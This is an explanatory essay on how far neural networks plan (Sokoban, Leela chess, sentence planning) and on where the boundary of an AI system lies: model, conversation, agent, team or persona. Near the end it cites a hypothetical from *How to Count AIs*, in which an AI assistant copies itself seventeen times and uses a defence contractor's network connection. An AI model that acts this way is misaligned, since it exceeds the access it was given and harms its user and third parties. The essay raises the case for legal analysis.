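A model can wait until late in a line to choose its rhyme, but some tasks make waiting harder. In the *sentence planning* task from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), a model must write a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model's sentences almost always had exactly the right length for targets of up to ten words, and the median error at 24 words was less than four words. Counting down the remaining words can help a model put "telescope" in the right position, but the model also has to choose earlier words that make "telescope" a sensible ending.

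### Sokoban and chess

Planning is easier to study in games because researchers know the rules and can work out which future moves matter. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban without an explicit model of the game. The researchers said that a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Simple probes of the network's activations could predict, for each square of the maze, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. These predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

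Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some puzzles, an obvious route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the obvious one wouldn't work. The network also formed plans in mazes where walls appeared or disappeared, a test much like the one with the closed bridge.

To test whether the network's plans affected its moves, Bush and colleagues built 200 mazes with a short path and a long one. The network normally took the short path. They altered its activations to mark the squares on that path as ones it would never enter, and to point it towards the start of the long path. When they altered activations in the last layer, the network solved the maze by the long path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random changes of similar size. They repeated part of the intervention at every step, so it may have blocked some moves directly.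 However, in their examples the decoded plan also changed to follow the long path.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples. Still, the plans became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, which wouldn't happen if it were reading its plans from a stored table.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. Without the search, the network has to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that the network's choice in difficult positions could depend on its representation of later moves, including the one it would make after its opponent replied. The paper didn't test whether the network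 compared different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. A network can therefore look ahead a fair way with a fixed amount of computation, but unlike the Sokoban network, this one can't keep improving its plan while it waits.

A network can also find the winning move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the network finally chose another. Tests taken from Jenner and colleagues showed that the network was still looking ahead in these positions. In 97 per cent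 of them, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the winning move above the one the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues think the network drops the right move because it has learned to prefer safe moves, which usually helps but goes wrong when a player has to sacrifice a piece. When they weakened this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles in which it had dropped the right move. If they had judged the network only by its answers, they would have underestimated how well it looks ahead.

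### Planning by degrees

Planning can vary in depth, which is how far ahead a system looks. The Qwen models looked one word ahead to choose "an", Claude prepared for "rabbit" six words in advance, and Leela's network can look seven moves ahead. Planning can also vary in flexibility, which is how well a system copes when its goal or surroundings change, and in how much the system relies on a model of the world.

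A system can have one of these without the others. A chess player who has memorised an opening can play fifteen good moves without working out where any of them leads, whereas a beginner who thinks one move ahead in an unfamiliar position is planning, though not very far. The app with stored predictions can handle a new destination but not a closed bridge.

The amount of planning also depends on the task. Gemma-2-2B planned some programs and improvised others, and the largest Qwen model planned ahead to choose "an" but did little planning for rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning piecemeal, starting with common tasks where it most improves their predictions. Maar and colleagues likewise found that a model can use different attention heads for planning rhymes than for planning answers.

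Planning comes in degrees, but only above a minimum. The app with the table doesn't plan at all, however large its table is, because it never uses a prediction of where a turn leads. The app with stored predictions is borderline because it uses predictions but made them all in advance. A model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming just about qualifies, and the Sokoban network clearly does.

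To find out how well the travel agent plans, researchers could tell it before it starts that the railway to the airport will be closed on the morning of the flight. A good planner would look for a bus before buying a ticket, and choose a flight it could reach by bus. If the agent had written out a plan, the researchers could edit it and see whether the booking changed. If it hadn't, they could look for an internal state that represents the flight it will book, and replace it with one for an evening flight. The agent should then look up a later bus before booking the evening flight.

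## Which thing has the capacity: the model, the conversation, the agent or the team

"The travel agent" can refer to a file of weights, to the processing of one conversation, or to the program that also keeps notes and pays for tickets. Anyone who tests the travel agent for goals, beliefs or plans has to test one of these, and they won't all give the same result.

The graded definition also needs a boundary between the system and its environment, because sensing and acting both cross it. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When someone feels their way through a dark room with a stick, it is natural to count the stick as part of what does the sensing, but when they examine the stick, it is one of the things they sense. Similarly, someone studying a program that learns from reward can count its whole neural network as the agent or only the last few layers. In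 the second case, the earlier layers belong to the environment, and the agent's best policy may be different.

### Four boundaries around one program

The table shows what senses, remembers and acts when we draw the boundary in four places.

| Boundary | What senses | What remembers | What acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | Nothing | The weights hold the results of training, but nothing retrieves them | Nothing |
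| One conversation | The running model, which receives messages as tokens | The text so far and the activations computed from it | The model, which outputs text |
| The model with memory and tools | The search tools, whose results reach the model as text | The text so far and a file of notes from earlier trips | The harness, which makes the purchases that the model requests |
| A team of three such agents | One agent checks fares and another checks trains | Each agent's notes and a file they share | The third agent, which buys the tickets |

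The weights alone don't meet the definition, since a file processes nothing until a computer runs it. The conversation, the agent and the team all meet it, but they differ in particular capacities, such as memory. A new conversation with the bare model has no record that the user refuses to fly before eight in the morning, whereas the agent, which uses the same weights, can find this in its notes.

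A team can have a capacity that its members lack. Suppose one agent writes in a shared file that the first train arrives at 7:10, another writes that the cheapest flight leaves at 6:40, and ordinary code compares the two times and deletes the flight. The team has rejected the flight because the train arrives too late, although no agent had both facts. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires a system with "functional agency" to generate actions towards an objective and to represent how actions lead to outcomes, among other things. One agent could generate the actions and another could represent how they lead to outcomes, so the team might qualify even if neither agent did.

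A team can also lack a capacity that each of its agents has. Each agent might be able to plan a sensible trip by itself, but if one buys a flight from Amsterdam and another buys a train ticket to Brussels airport, the team has planned badly.

### A slime mould on a graph

Solé and colleagues use the slime mould to show how a result can depend on both sides of a boundary. In an open dish, the mould spreads irregularly towards chemical traces of food. Experimenters can instead confine it to a graph, a set of points joined by channels, with food at some of the points. The mould then forms tubes along the channels and eventually connects the food by short routes.

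The cost of moving fluid through a tube is proportional to LQ²/D, where L is the tube's length, Q is the flow and D is how easily the tube conducts it. The flow divides between the tubes in whatever way makes the total cost lowest. Suppose two channels connect the same two points, one of length 1 and the other of length 2, and that D is 1 in both. If 3 units have to flow between the points, 2 will take the short channel and 1 the long:

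- **2 units short, 1 long:** 1 × 2² + 2 × 1² = 6
- **Equal flow:** 1 × 1.5² + 2 × 1.5² = 6.75
- **All through the short channel:** 1 × 3² = 9

The mould then reinforces the tube that carries more flow, which raises D there and draws in even more flow, while the other tube withers.

Electric current divides between two wires in the same way, but an ordinary wire doesn't thicken when it carries more current. The mould contributes this reinforcement and is the only part of the setup that adapts, while the experimenters contribute the possible routes and their lengths. Solé and colleagues conclude that the path comes from the "joint action" of organism and apparatus, and that the mould doesn't find it by representing the alternatives internally.

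Some of the capacities involved may belong to the mould rather than to the pair, since it will also reinforce busy tubes on another graph. Adams and Aizawa have long argued that a cognitive process can depend on something outside it without that thing becoming part of the process. A swimmer needs water, for example, but the ability to swim belongs to the swimmer.

Replacing one of the partners helps to show what each contributes, and this also works for a model and its tools. Suppose a search tool lists only flights that a passenger can reach by the first train, with the cheapest at the top. An agent that always buys the first flight on the list will book sensible trips without planning them. Researchers can then give the same model an unfiltered list. If it buys a 6:40 flight that leaves before the first train arrives, its earlier bookings were sensible because of the tool's filter. If it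 rejects that flight and looks for one the passenger can reach, the model could do the filtering itself.

We can't determine a system's boundary by exchanging its parts. Solé and colleagues admit that the boundary of a hybrid system can be ambiguous. Experimenters, design software and laboratory robots produce xenobots, which are small moving bodies made from frog cells, and continue to shape what they become. If everything that contributes to a result is part of the system, then a xenobot includes the people and equipment in the laboratory.

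### A person working with a model

Who deserves the credit also varies between the instrumental, cooperative and integrated pairs that Solé and colleagues distinguish.

In an instrumental pair, the human makes the decisions and chooses among the few things the machine can do. When someone sorts flights by price on a website and picks one, the person, not the website, has planned the trip. The attention these tools require limits how many a person can use at once.

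In a cooperative pair, both partners have many possible courses of action, and the pair lasts only while some of these suit both. The user knows that buses make her ill, the model finds a train that connects with a later flight, and the itinerary depends on both contributions. As with the mould on the graph, we can say what each partner did but not which one found the route. Solé and colleagues describe the AI in such a pair as viable in its own right, which is hard to reconcile with the low agency they attribute to artificial systems elsewhere.

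In an integrated pair, such as a person with a future brain–computer interface, the human's ability to monitor and correct the whole is what matters. Suppose a traveller lets a model choose all her trips, and it keeps booking night buses. If she notices and objects, the close connection helps, because her correction takes effect at once. But she might come to believe the model's claim that she likes night buses, while the model treats her agreement as confirmation. Deleting the model's note about night buses wouldn't be enough, because she would soon tell it the same thing again. To explain this mistake, we have to treat the traveller and the model as one system.

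### Models, instances and threads

Philosophers who ask what, if anything, has a language model's beliefs and goals look for something whose beliefs and goals are reasonably consistent. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the candidates.

The best argument for saying that the model has the capacity is that it lasts longer than a conversation, which may be over in minutes. The same weights supply the same facts about Lisbon to every conversation. But the same model can be a helpful assistant in one conversation and play a villain in another, and no single set of desires predicts both. Chalmers points out that a model, understood as an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change during a conversation, whereas whatever we are talking to seems to change. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who are interpretivists, attribute beliefs and desires to individual conversations.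 In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein calls it misguided to look for one set of beliefs and desires that fits the whole model.

A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. It has the advantage of being a definite object that does the computing. But a company may process one message in a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can work on many unrelated conversations at once.

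Another candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison of it to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though many machines maintain it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a chatbot persists in the way users imagine. He compares using one to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, even if each doctor reads a full transcript of the last visit.

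Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than a transcript connects the steps of a conversation. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that it can retrieve later. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it can draw on 64,000 such links (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens). The number alone proves little, since a video game also stores a great deal from moment to moment. It is better evidence that some of the links carry states such as Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit". If the conversation moves to another server, the same model usually rereads the transcript and recreates almost exactly the same results.

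Switching to a different model is a harder case. Some companies do this during a conversation when a question needs more reasoning. The new model computes its own intermediate results from the transcript, so if it took over after "His hunger", it might plan to end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin would say that the conversation now involves a second mind. Chalmers prefers to say that we talk to a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation's history from the one before. The thread lasts as long as the user thinks it does, but Birch's comparison to a different doctor reading the notes fits it well, because a different model is now reading the transcript.

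Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, imagines two models alternately writing the tokens of a text, and expects that the text would still make sense. Two minds would share every sentence on the virtual-instance view, but there would be only one mind on the thread view, although perhaps neither model would have planned the whole sentence.

### Personas

The remaining candidate is the persona, a stable character with recognisable values and traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had three models play 275 roles and compared their activations in each. The activations differed most along a line from characters like a teacher or librarian, who resemble the usual assistant, to characters like a ghost or demon. Llama 3.3 70B still said that it was a language model when playing an engineer, but denied this after the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant's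 end of the line. Another model drifted the same way without being pushed, during a conversation with repeated questions about its experience, and began to say that it was conscious. Chalmers calls characters of this kind "Aura", after the sort of name that users give them.

On what Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view, Aura's mind replaces the assistant's partway through the conversation. The best argument for this is that the two characters want different things, so we predict the conversation badly if we attribute one set of desires to all of it. But Aura still has access to everything the assistant said and planned, and a large change in character may not be enough to replace one mind with another. Most people would say that the railway worker Phineas Gage survived his accident, even though he became a very different man after an iron rod went through his brain.

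Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona lasts from one reply to the next. In a conversation where a model had become Aura, they altered only the results stored from its own earlier replies, shifting them about 15 per cent towards the assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original results and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. This is a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a persona persists through the same links that hold a virtual instance together. If so, that is a difficulty for the view that the persona, rather than the instance, holds beliefs.

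The model-persona view treats Aura as one mind across all its conversations. A user who loses her account and brings Aura back in a new conversation may well feel that it is the same character. But if two users tell their Auras contradictory news, this one mind will believe both and have no way of noticing the contradiction. Beckmann and Butlin answer that such a mind would have separate branches, which hold different beliefs because they have had different experiences. Their view also requires personas to have natural boundaries, and the evidence for these is still limited.

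### Evidence and purpose

Agreement between different conversations is weak evidence that a single thing holds the belief, because the same weights produce all the answers, and two thermometers from the same factory also agree. Agreement can also hide opposing goals, as when two copies of the travel agent work for rival customers and search in the same way until only one seat is left. Disagreement does not show that there are two believers either, since a person can reach different conclusions on different days.

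A better test of whether two copies of a model share a belief is to tell one that the railway is closed and see whether the other looks for a bus. If it doesn't, the copies don't share that belief, although they share their weights. If they also share a file of notes, the second copy may well learn about the closure from it. Researchers can test personas by checking whether belief-like and desire-like states change with the character. Beckmann and Butlin cite one study in which the same direction in a model's activations tracked both the assistant's liking for creative writing and an "evil" persona's liking for phishing. In another, models that played historical figures mostly kept their usual representations of what was true. Some characters therefore seem to affect much more of a model than others.

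These experiments can show what two processes share, but not how much they must share to count as one believer. Some researchers want the system itself, not an observer, to determine the boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues, as Barandiaran and colleagues do, that relying on an observer leads to an endless regress. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests that an agent maintains its own causal borders. A cell fits this approach well because it builds its own membrane. But a company maintains the travel agent's weights, its notes and the connections between them, so all four boundaries in the table would probably fail a standard of self-maintained borders.

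In practice, where people draw the boundary depends on their purpose. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine that someone lets an AI assistant improve their slow home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The example raises the question of how many AI actors were involved.

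Arbel and colleagues say that the law needs two ways to identify AI systems. "Thin" identity connects each action to a responsible human, so all copies of a system could count together if they work for the same person. "Thick" identity picks out AI systems with stable goals, so that a penalty will influence the one that did the harm. For this purpose, counting the copies together would be a mistake if their goals differed, because punishing one might not deter another.

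Arbel and colleagues propose using the law to create suitable boundaries. An "A-corp" would be a company that humans own and AI systems run, with its own money and a digital certificate for authorising its actions. The systems in charge would risk losing that money if they shared control with others whose goals differed, so Arbel and colleagues expect each company to develop consistent goals over time. This is a prediction about incentives, and a badly run A-corp might go bankrupt before its goals became consistent. But the proposal shows that people can sometimes create a boundary when they can't find an existing one.

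A person's purpose can justify where they draw the boundary of a system, but it doesn't determine what that system can do. A developer who wants to fix the model's reading of timetables has a good reason to study single conversations, and a customer who wants the travel agent to remember her has a good reason to count its notes as part of the system. Whichever system they choose, they still have to test whether it remembers that she won't fly before eight.
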